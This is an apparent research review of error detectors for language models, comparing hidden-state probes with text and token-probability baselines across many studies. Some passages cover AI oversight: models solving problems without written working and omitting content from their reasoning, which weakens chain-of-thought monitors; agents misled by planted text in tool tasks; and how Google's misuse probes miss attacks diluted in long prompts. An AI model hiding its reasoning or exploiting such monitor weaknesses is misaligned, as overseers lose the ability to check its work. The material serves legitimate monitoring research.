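Li and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the first task, each model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier from a public catalogue. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique counted as right. By this standard, 8% of Qwen's answers and 4% of Llama's were wrong. In the second task, each model answered about 1,750 multiple-choice questions and got 18–19% wrong.

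The baseline combined five kinds of information:

- the identifier or option letter that the model chose
- surface features, such as length
- the wording of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers
- the wording of the question

A logistic regression turned each kind into a score, and another combined the five scores. The full detector also used a sixth score, from a linear probe 70% of the way through the model's layers. The table gives AUROCs, with 95% intervals for the gain from adding the probe.

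| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001–0.003) |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001–0.008) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019–0.039) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045–0.075) |
| Llama, multiple choice, baseline also reads the full response | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 (0.026–0.052) |

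Every interval excludes zero, so the hidden states did add something. The probe added least in the identifier task, where it looked best on its own, because the baseline was already so accurate that it left almost no room for improvement. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, possibly because the same invented identifiers appeared in both the training and test answers and the detector memorised them. An operator with the catalogue could look up the identifier and wouldn't need either detector.

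In a further test, Li and colleagues kept whole blocks of identifiers out of the training data. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.029 (0.014–0.043). This test also changed which identifiers counted towards the label, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that hidden states help more when the detector can't rely on memory.

The last two rows of the table show how much the gain depends on the baseline. Llama usually explains its choice, but the first baseline read only the text of the option Llama chose. When the baseline read the whole response, the gain fell by about a third, to 0.039. This means that out of 100 random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the detector ranks about four more pairs correctly than the baseline does. Qwen usually replies with just a letter, so reading its full response made almost no difference.

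Removing the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers had a much larger effect. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the detector with hidden states also fell, from 0.849 to 0.825. An operator who can read hidden states can also read token probabilities, so the gain of 0.029 is more relevant to deciding whether to build a probe.

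The probe still has a practical advantage because it needs only one answer per question, while the baseline needs six. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen, the probe alone did slightly better than the full baseline. It could therefore replace the repeated answers even where combining it with them helps little.

The baseline represented text by counting words and short strings of characters. Adding semantic entropy or a language model's judgement of the answer might have reduced the gain further. A more complex probe wouldn't necessarily have increased the gain. A small neural network on Qwen's hidden states added only 0.0045 in multiple choice, with an interval that included zero. The results also come from two fairly small models and one subject, and Li and colleagues treat the Llama runs as exploratory.

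### Eleven features of written reasoning

A text detector has much more to analyse when a model reasons at length before answering. Subhnil and colleagues studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 35,854 hard maths problems, with at least four attempts at each. Their text baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked or abandoned its work, where the final answer appeared, and the number of sentences. The classifier combined many small decision trees and did not judge whether any step was mathematically correct.

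These features predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. A probe that read the hidden states at each step of the reasoning reached 0.81 for both models. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features raised the AUROC by 0.037 and 0.041, gains similar to the one Li and colleagues found for Llama.

Before the test, Subhnil and colleagues decided that a probe would have to beat the best detector without hidden states by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. The probe led by only 0.035 and 0.036, so it failed. Against a plain logistic regression on the same eleven features, which scored only 0.755 and 0.738, it would have led by 0.059 and 0.071 and passed. The result therefore depended on how well the researchers had built the detector they compared the probe with.

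They then looked at which wrong answers the probe missed. They had the model continue several times from many points in each failed attempt and counted how often it reached the right answer. A point counted as recoverable if more than 10% of continuations succeeded from that point or from a later one in the same attempt. They used these results to sort the failures into three types. The table shows how common each type was for the 8-billion-parameter model and how often the probe missed it, meaning that the probe gave the wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

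| Type of failure | Share of wrong answers, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recoverable even from the start | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Recoverable until one particular step | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable throughout | 9% | 49% | 47% |

Overall, the probe missed roughly 70% of the smaller model's wrong answers and 78% of the larger one's, even though it was well calibrated (its average error was 1 to 2 percentage points). A calibrated probe can miss this many because only 17–20% of attempts were wrong, and when most answers are right, it rarely gives an answer less than a 50% chance of being correct. An operator could raise the threshold from 50% to 90%, which would catch more errors but withhold more right answers.

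The probe most often caught failures that were recoverable throughout, which are also the type that running the model again is most likely to fix. It did worst on problems that were beyond the model's ability and on attempts that one bad step had ruined. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure the text baseline's misses by type, so it's unclear whether its eleven features have the same weakness.

This depends partly on how the probe is trained. The 8B probe scored an attempt ruined by one step higher than a fully recoverable one in 76% of random pairs. A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, did so in only 40%. Both probes read the same hidden states, so those states contain some information about the type of failure that the first probe didn't use. The probes also differed in other ways, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the training labels.

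Finding the step where an attempt went wrong was even harder. For the smaller model, a rule that always picked the same fraction of the way through the reasoning came within two steps of the right place in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained to find the error did so in 46.3%, and none of its ten training runs beat the rule. Averaging five of these probes gave a small improvement under one of two training settings. Reviewers can't yet rely on such a probe to find where a long calculation failed.

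Two flaws may have hurt the probes' performance. The software misaligned the text, so in about half of the attempts it read the hidden state for the final step from an earlier step. The labels for the failing step are also noisy, because they were estimated from 4 to 16 continuations at each point. The study is good evidence that simple text features are a strong competitor to probes, but weaker evidence about how well probes on hidden states could perform at best.

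### Reading a closed model's answer with an open model

Customers of a closed model can't read its hidden states, but they can give its answers to an open-weight model and read that model's hidden states instead. *Grounding Probes* tests this on systems that fetch documents and pass them to a model along with the user's question. The second model, called the observer, processes the documents, the question and the finished answer as plain text in a single pass, without generating any text. Its hidden states at a layer near the middle are averaged over the tokens of the answer, and a logistic regression uses the average to estimate the probability that the documents fail to support some part of the answer.

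The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 answers that people had checked against the documents. They tested it on 2,700 more from six models, including the closed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These are the AUROCs, with ranges for four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the observer whether any part of the answer is unsupported | 0.42–0.73 |
| LettuceDetect, a smaller model trained to mark unsupported text | 0.864 |
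| Probe on the observer's hidden states | 0.879–0.894 |
| Largest observer's probe and LettuceDetect, averaged | 0.924 |

The probe scored at least 0.166 higher than the same observer model did when prompted with a question. That gap probably exaggerates the value of hidden states, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples while the prompt included none, and the researchers tried only one wording. LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same human labels as the probe. The best probe scored 0.030 higher than LettuceDetect (0.015–0.045), although the probe's observer model was about 35 times larger.

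These figures overstate how well a detector would work on a single closed model. The six models' rates of unsupported answers ranged from 9% to 56%, so a detector scores higher if it can tell a weak model's answers from a strong one's. The largest observer's AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.857 when it is measured separately for each model and then averaged. On GPT-4's answers it was 0.811, but that figure is imprecise because only 42 of the 450 answers were unsupported.

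A customer who switches to a new model may not need a new probe. When the researchers left one of the six models out of the training data, the probe's score on that model's answers fell by at most about 0.02. But all six models date from 2023. The default threshold also worked poorly for the two models with few unsupported answers, so a customer would have to set a new threshold. The study did not test answers about medicine, law or finance.

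The probe's score depends only on the documents, the question and the answer. Suppose a closed model writes "4 grams" with probability 0.99 in one run and 0.35 in another. If the text is the same, the observer's hidden states and the probe's score are also the same. The probe therefore detects text that the documents don't support, whether or not the model that wrote it was unsure. It would tend to pass a wrong dose copied from an outdated leaflet, and to flag a correct dose that the leaflet doesn't mention. To measure the closed model's own doubt, the customer still needs repeated answers, or token probabilities where the provider returns them.

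This makes an observer probe a way of reading text, so it belongs with the text-only methods even though it uses hidden states. *Grounding Probes* doesn't compare it with a probe on the writing model's own hidden states, so how much worse it performs without them is unknown for this task. But Obeso and colleagues' probes usually lost little performance when applied to another model's text. If that holds more widely, customers of closed models lose less than they might expect from having no access to hidden states, at least for errors that a good reader could notice.

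### What visible reasoning reveals, and why it may reveal less

The eleven text features worked because the models wrote out their reasoning. When the final answer is just "4 grams", the reasoning may show that the model first arrived at 3, or that it had to guess the patient's weight. A pharmacist can read this without a probe or any training data. The written reasoning is also one of the few places to find signs of uncertainty after long reasoning, when the answer's token probabilities reveal little.

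Most research on reading visible reasoning concerns misconduct, not factual errors. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning detect misbehaviour better than those that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also describes a potentially large advantage from reading the reasoning, but warns that larger models or changes in training could weaken it. Reading the reasoning probably helps detect uncertainty as well. The AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 from the eleven features are more direct evidence of that, but only for maths.

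The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks whether this source of evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI expects monitoring to catch mistakes, among other things. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor is typically another AI model, which reviews the system's actions and reasoning text.

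Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. They base this on tests of unreleased models. One such property is a model's need to write down its working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without any written working, including problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the estimated limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

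Calculating a dose from a patient's weight takes a pharmacist far less than 40 minutes, so a model with this ability could probably do the whole calculation without writing any of it. Any uncertainty during the calculation would then not show in the text. The test measured what the model can do, not what it usually does, so the model may still write out its steps. But a short, smooth explanation from such a model is weaker evidence that the calculation went smoothly.

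OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. Its researchers measured two things: how well models reason without written steps, and how well they can control the content of their written reasoning. They found that the first improves as a pretrained model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it comes directly from the training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

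$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}}$$

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress also reduces the need for written working. Some changes to a model's architecture reduce this need too. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures.

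A model's control over its written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. AISI's tests also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often models omit things in ordinary use. Still, an operator who asks for brief, confident working notes could unintentionally remove the signs of doubt that a reviewer needs.

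OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their visible reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, the small gains from hidden states that Li and colleagues and Subhnil and colleagues measured may grow. Both groups tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Subhnil and colleagues' text baseline could use the long reasoning their models wrote. With less written evidence, the baseline would be weaker and hidden states could add more, as they did when Li and colleagues removed information. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, however, only the developer could use hidden states.

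## Tests on unfamiliar inputs and on confident errors

Most of the AUROCs so far come from test questions that resemble the detector's training questions. A deployed model also gets questions unlike those (distribution shift), and it makes some errors while showing little measurable uncertainty. Detectors do worse in both situations, and a high benchmark score can hide this.

### Nineteen features on seven datasets

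Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of probe input under matched conditions. They used five open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of short-answer, yes–no or multiple-choice questions. Each dataset supplied about 1,000 answers, 80% of them for training.

Some of the inputs were raw hidden states, with thousands of numbers. Another, the lookback ratio, compares the model's attention to the question with its attention to its own earlier output. The most compressed inputs were summaries such as internal variance, which has only three numbers: the token entropy and two measures of how much the hidden state varies across layers. One of those two is circular variance. With $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_\ell$ as the average hidden state of the answer's tokens at layer $\ell$, it is

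$$V = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_\ell}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}_\ell \rVert} \right\rVert$$

It is 0 when the hidden states at all layers point in the same direction and 1 when the directions cancel out.

The table gives AUROCs for linear probes. The first column of results averages all five models and the other two cover only Qwen3 8B, so the drops from the first column to the others are approximate.

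| Input to the probe | Same dataset | Other dataset, same format | Other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Token entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

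On familiar data, raw hidden states and attention were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled answers gave most of the benefit. Probes with more layers improved some weak inputs but added little to the strong ones, and they generally did worse on unfamiliar data.

The hidden-state probes lost little performance when moved from trivia to science questions, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the format changed. A probe with thousands of weights can learn details of the training format, while a probe on three numbers has much less room to do so. Even a probe on a single number can fail on new data, because a linear probe of this kind mainly learns whether high values mean right or wrong, and its AUROC falls below 0.5 if that relationship reverses. The ranking of inputs also changed considerably on Gemma 3 12B, so an operator should test internal variance on its own model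 before relying on it.

The results also depended on the training labels and the prompt. In a sample of SciQ science answers, labels based on word overlap with a reference answer agreed with a human about 55% of the time, compared with 94% for labels from a language model. Asking the model for one sentence of reasoning before the answer usually made errors harder to detect than asking for the answer alone.

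### From short questions to open-ended text

A hospital may have many exam questions with known answers but few labelled discharge summaries. Srey and colleagues tested a similar change of input by training probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from the seven datasets and applying them to free text. Three models wrote up to 512 tokens about each of 500 subjects, including people, books and cities. One language model split the texts into single factual claims, and another, GPT-5.4 Mini, labelled them.

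For comparison, the team also trained probes on 256 claims from one set of biographies. These are the average AUROCs on the eight other sets of texts:

| Detector | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Internal variance, trained on the seven datasets | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
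| Last hidden state, trained on the seven datasets | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Last hidden state, trained on biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The last probe had scored 0.78, 0.74 and 0.66 on the biographies themselves, so its performance fell considerably even when both the training and test texts were open-ended.

Srey and colleagues conclude that probes trained on benchmarks are a useful starting point when no labels exist for the new task. That conclusion is less persuasive because the best probe trained on the seven datasets beat token entropy by less than 0.01 on each of the three models. Internal variance, which includes token entropy, did no better than token entropy alone on any of them. An operator without labels from its own domain could therefore start with token entropy and build a probe once it has some.

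All the scores may be somewhat too low because of noisy labels. Outside the first set of biographies, GPT-5.4 Mini judged the claims without any reference documents, so it probably mislabelled some of them.

### A study that found almost no transfer

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They trained detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. With Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression on hidden states scored 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on SQuAD. Four other detectors scored 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD. A regression trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, which is the same kind of task as SQuAD, also scored 0.51.

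The two studies' results are fairly similar for large shifts. When the format changed, the AUROC of Srey and colleagues' hidden-state probes fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, and that of their lookback ratio fell to 0.55. The studies' results differ for small shifts, because Srey and colleagues' probes stayed at about 0.79 when moved between datasets with the same format.

Several differences could explain this. Dubanowska and colleagues looked for statements that the documents didn't support, while most of Srey and colleagues' short-answer questions tested facts the model had to recall. The detectors in the 2025 study were also weak from the start. The logistic regression scored only 0.64 to 0.69 on any single RAGTruth task, so its score had less room to fall than that of a probe starting at 0.82. The study also used an older model, Llama 2 7B, and did not test compressed inputs such as internal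 variance.

Other results suggest that poor transfer is common. Preiß (2025) explored 130 probe designs in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* and found that the two best did not transfer between three benchmarks. Training on two benchmarks in succession sometimes reduced the drop in performance. Long inputs can also be a problem, as Google found with probes on its Gemini models.

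A hospital shouldn't assume that a probe trained on exam questions will work on discharge summaries. The evidence is more encouraging for a probe trained on one set of short dosing questions and used on another, but the hospital would still need to test it.

### How a benchmark can flatter a probe

The 0.80 on RAGTruth is misleading because a detector can score well by identifying the task rather than the errors. RAGTruth combines three tasks, and Llama 2 7B's answers contained errors in 52% of cases for question answering, 46% for summarising and 86% for writing text from structured data. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that labels every structured-data answer wrong and every other answer right. It scored 0.71 without examining any answer, while ReDeEP, the leading detector at the time, scored at most 0.75. One version of ReDeEP scored 0.73 overall but only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 on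 the separate tasks.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about drug interactions, 90 of them wrongly, and 100 about doses, 30 of them wrongly. A detector gives every interaction answer a high doubt score and every dose answer a low one. Its AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer is about interactions and a random right one is about doses, plus half the chance that both are about the same topic:

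$$\frac{90}{120}\cdot\frac{70}{80} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{90}{120}\cdot\frac{10}{80} + \frac{30}{120}\cdot\frac{70}{80}\right) \approx 0.81$$

Within either topic the AUROC is 0.5. A hospital can check for this by calculating the AUROC separately for each type of question.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports even higher scores, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for linear probes on four datasets. It used three models with their parameters rounded to 4 bits. But the datasets supplied a right and a wrong answer, or a true and a false claim, for the models to read, so the probes were never tested on the models' own mistakes.

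Differences in style could explain some of the scores, particularly the 0.998 on HaluEval, where GPT-style models wrote the wrong answers. A simple measure of attention in the model's first layer separated right from wrong HaluEval answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. The study's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the supplied text supports the answer. But a difference in length or phrasing could produce the same separation, especially since the first layer has processed very little of the meaning. The study has no baseline that uses only the text or its length, so the cause remains uncertain.

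The true and false statements in the fourth dataset differ by one key word, such as "Paris" or "Berlin", so style can't explain the probe's perfect scores there. Repeated facts might explain them, because the dataset has 400 statements about only 78 facts. The study split the data by label rather than by fact, so the probe could have seen the same fact in training and testing.

Scores are lower when models write their own answers. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a detector they call "Aiersilan-style", apparently after the quantised-model study's author. It scored between 0.65 and 0.87 on four benchmarks when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers. The two sets of tests used different questions, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much scores are inflated when the model doesn't write the answers.

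### Errors that a model repeats

A model can also be confidently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors where the sampled answers varied, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each test. The table shows each detector's AUROC, averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ.

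| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset, plus a second model's probe | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition, because they were selected for having samples that agree. Correct answers sometimes vary between samples, so their semantic entropy can be slightly higher than that of the errors. Probes still detected many of these errors, which is a more informative result. However, Tan and colleagues trained those probes specifically on self-consistent errors, so a probe trained on a typical mixture of errors might do worse.

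A single AUROC can hide the problem. If a share $q$ of all errors is self-consistent, and the right answers are the same in both comparisons, the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = q\,A_{\text{repeated}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{varying}}$$

With the table's figures for semantic entropy, this gives 0.84 when 10% of errors are self-consistent and 0.71 when 40% are. A hospital could find either number acceptable, even though the detector is useless for errors the model repeats.

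The share of errors that are self-consistent may grow as models improve. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied across repeated answers, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model, trained a probe on its hidden states, and took a weighted average of that probe's score and the score from the original model's probe. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825, the 70B model's probe 0.874 and the two together 0.879, so most of the improvement came from using a larger model to process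 the answer.

### Confident errors despite knowing the answer

A repeated error doesn't always mean that the model learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied cases in which the model could give the right answer but confidently gave a wrong one after a change to the prompt. They identified these in three steps:

1. They kept questions that the model answered correctly in all six attempts.
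2. They asked the questions again after an introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the wrong answers.
3. They measured the model's certainty in those answers and counted the ones above a cutoff. They chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the cutoff, depending on the model, prompt and measure. These percentages cover only errors on questions the model had already answered correctly, so they don't measure how common confident errors are overall. Later training made the problem worse. About 20% of the pretrained Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors were above 0.9.

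Confident errors under two different introductions overlapped more than chance would explain. For tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, 36% of all the confident errors from either introduction were shared, compared with 8% for random sets of errors. Most of the confident errors still occurred with only one introduction. A hospital might catch some of these by rewording the question and comparing the answers, whereas sampling ten answers to the same prompt would miss them. Simhi and colleagues did not test rewording as a detector.

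### Matching detectors to the cause of an error

Tong and colleagues suggest why a model might fail to use what it knows. In one of their questions, the model must decide whether a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The All-Stars clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him, possibly because it associates Warner Bros. more strongly with him than with Stewart.

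They call each such association a key $k$. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

The model can err by favouring the wrong key or by linking the right key to a wrong answer. Tong and colleagues used repeated answers and separate tests of what the model knew to sort errors into four types. They left some errors unlabelled and used different sorting rules for different benchmarks, so the share of each type is only roughly comparable between benchmarks.

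| Type of error | TriviaQA | ScientistQA | GSM8K (school maths) | DROP (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge: the model has learned something false | 48% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge: the model has no reliable answer | 37% | 43% | 21% | 24% |
| Distraction: a misleading association wins | 11% | 35% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable reasoning: small changes alter the answer | 2% | 15% | 20% | 10% |

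Wrong knowledge and distraction can both produce confident errors. Tong and colleagues argue that checking a source is the most direct way to catch wrong knowledge. For distraction, they propose removing influential words from the question one at a time. If the words "Warner Bros." in the question caused a wrong answer, removing them may lead the model to the right one. If the original answer was right, removing influential words is more likely to make the model uncertain than to change its answer.

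On ScientistQA questions whose answers Llama 3.1 8B was known to have learned, a classifier based on such changes had an AUROC of 0.91. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.67 and semantic entropy 0.52. A simpler checker with access to the scientists' full profiles did about as well as the first classifier, scoring 0.93.

The four error types don't fully explain which detector works best. On TriviaQA, only 11% of errors were distractions, yet removing words scored 0.95 and the best source checker 0.82. On school maths, removing words scored 0.75 and the Aiersilan-style detector 0.81. Removing words also takes many extra runs and needs a competing answer to compare with the model's. For the maths and reading questions, another language model had to invent that answer.

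How to detect a wrong drug dose depends on the likely cause of the error. If the model learned an outdated maximum dose, it may repeat that dose however the question is worded, so the obvious check is to compare its answer with the current label. If a patient's unusual history leads the model to give a wrong dose when it would otherwise give the right one, rewording the question or removing details could reveal the error.

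### Tool errors under hostile inputs

An AI agent, a model that acts through tool calls, may read text planted to mislead it. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on ordinary tool use still detects wrong commands when the agent has read such text.

The evaluation used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, under normal conditions and three hostile ones. The probe read the last layer's hidden state just before each tool call. No task appeared in both the training and test data. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the tool call's average token entropy. The ranges cover the three hostile conditions.

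| Model | Probe, normal | Entropy, normal | Probe, hostile | Entropy, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62–0.71 | 0.71–0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.43–0.73 | 0.76 |

Entropy did better than the probe in every case, even without hostile inputs. The probe failed most clearly on Qwen2.5 14B in one hostile condition, where its AUROC of 0.43 means it tended to rate wrong commands as safer than right ones. Bhandari and Lingthep compared the probe with simpler scores 72 times, and only six differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, all from that model and condition.

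This is weak evidence against probes in general. The three models had only 1,027 training examples between them, and where possible the researchers split these further to fit a separate probe for each step of a task. They also read only the last layer, while several previous studies found better results in earlier layers. The comparison also leaves out an advantage of the probe, which could still give a score in the 311 cases where the agent failed to make a required tool call. Entropy could not be computed in those cases because there were no tokens to compute it from.

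This result gives a bank reason to log token entropy for every tool call and to test any probe on hostile inputs before relying on it. Entropy performed steadily on hostile text designed to mislead the agent, but it might fail on text designed to make the agent's mistakes look confident.

### What a model change does to a probe

A probe's weights apply to one layer of one version of a model. Suppose an update changes the hidden state for the same text by $\Delta\mathbf{h}$. The probe's estimate becomes

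$$p' = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{h})$$

In the earlier example with two numbers, the probe estimated a 71% chance of error. If an update lowered the first number from 1.2 to 0.8, the same probe would estimate 52% for the same text.

If $\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{h}$ is the same for every answer, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the probabilities are no longer calibrated and any threshold needs resetting. If it differs between answers, the ranking can change too. A replacement model may also have hidden states of a different length. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 4,096 numbers per token, while Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584. Srey and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each model.

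Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and therefore its hidden states. It can also change which errors the model makes, so a probe trained beforehand might have to detect mistakes unlike those in its training data. Lower numerical precision rounds the parameters, which usually changes the hidden states less, but the change could still matter for answers that score near a threshold.

We don't yet know how much performance a probe loses after each kind of change. The quantised-model study fitted and tested its probes on 4-bit models, and Bhandari and Lingthep did the same with 8-bit ones. So a probe can work on a quantised model, but neither study fitted a probe at full precision and then tested it after quantisation.

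An operator should therefore treat any of these changes as a new model. It can keep a labelled set of questions, run them through the new version and remeasure the probe's AUROC and calibration. If the operator has to refit the probe, Srey and colleagues' results suggest that 128 to 256 labelled answers may be enough for familiar questions.

Another option is to read the answers with a separate observer model, as in *Grounding Probes*, and never update the observer. An update to the answering model then changes only the text that the probe reads.

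## Internal monitoring in deployed systems and the tools customers can use

Large AI developers already run probes on the hidden states of models in public use. The documented probes are meant to detect users misusing a model or the model breaking its rules, not wrong answers. They are still the best available evidence of how a probe's performance changes from benchmarks to real traffic.

### Google's probes for Gemini

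In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the settings of the deployed probes may differ.

Each probe reads the hidden states of one layer in the middle of the model, at every token of the user's prompt but not of the answer. The researchers trained it much as others train error probes, but with the labels "attack" and "harmless".

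Harmless and harmful requests in this field look alike. A student asking how hackers broke into a company in 2017 uses much the same words as someone who wants to carry out a similar attack. The test therefore included harmless security questions as well as ordinary coding requests. Some of the attacks in the test unfolded over several turns or used known tricks to get past safeguards. The team also tested prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with an attack request placed before, after or inside a body of code. They trained the selected probe only on much shorter prompts, because training on long ones takes much more compute.

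### Why averaging fails on long inputs

The simplest probe gives each of the $n$ tokens a score and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_j$$

Suppose, using invented scores, that every token of a 100-token attack request scores 5, every token of harmless code scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. With 100 tokens of code around the request, the average is 2 and the alarm goes off. With 899,900 tokens of code, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for code with no attack in it, and the alarm does not go off.

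The real probe failed this way, missing 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Its weights have to add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so enough unimportant tokens can still outweigh a few important ones.

One alternative is to take the highest score instead of the average. Kramár and colleagues call their version MultiMax. It has several heads, each with its own weights $\mathbf{v}_k$, and adds up each head's highest score:

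$$f = \sum_{k} \max_{j}\; \mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{y}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_j$ is the hidden state after a small neural network has processed it. Harmless tokens can no longer dilute an attack, but every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

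The probe that the team selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

$$f = \max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ its weight. One stray token has less effect on a window's average than on a plain maximum, and the rest of the prompt has none.

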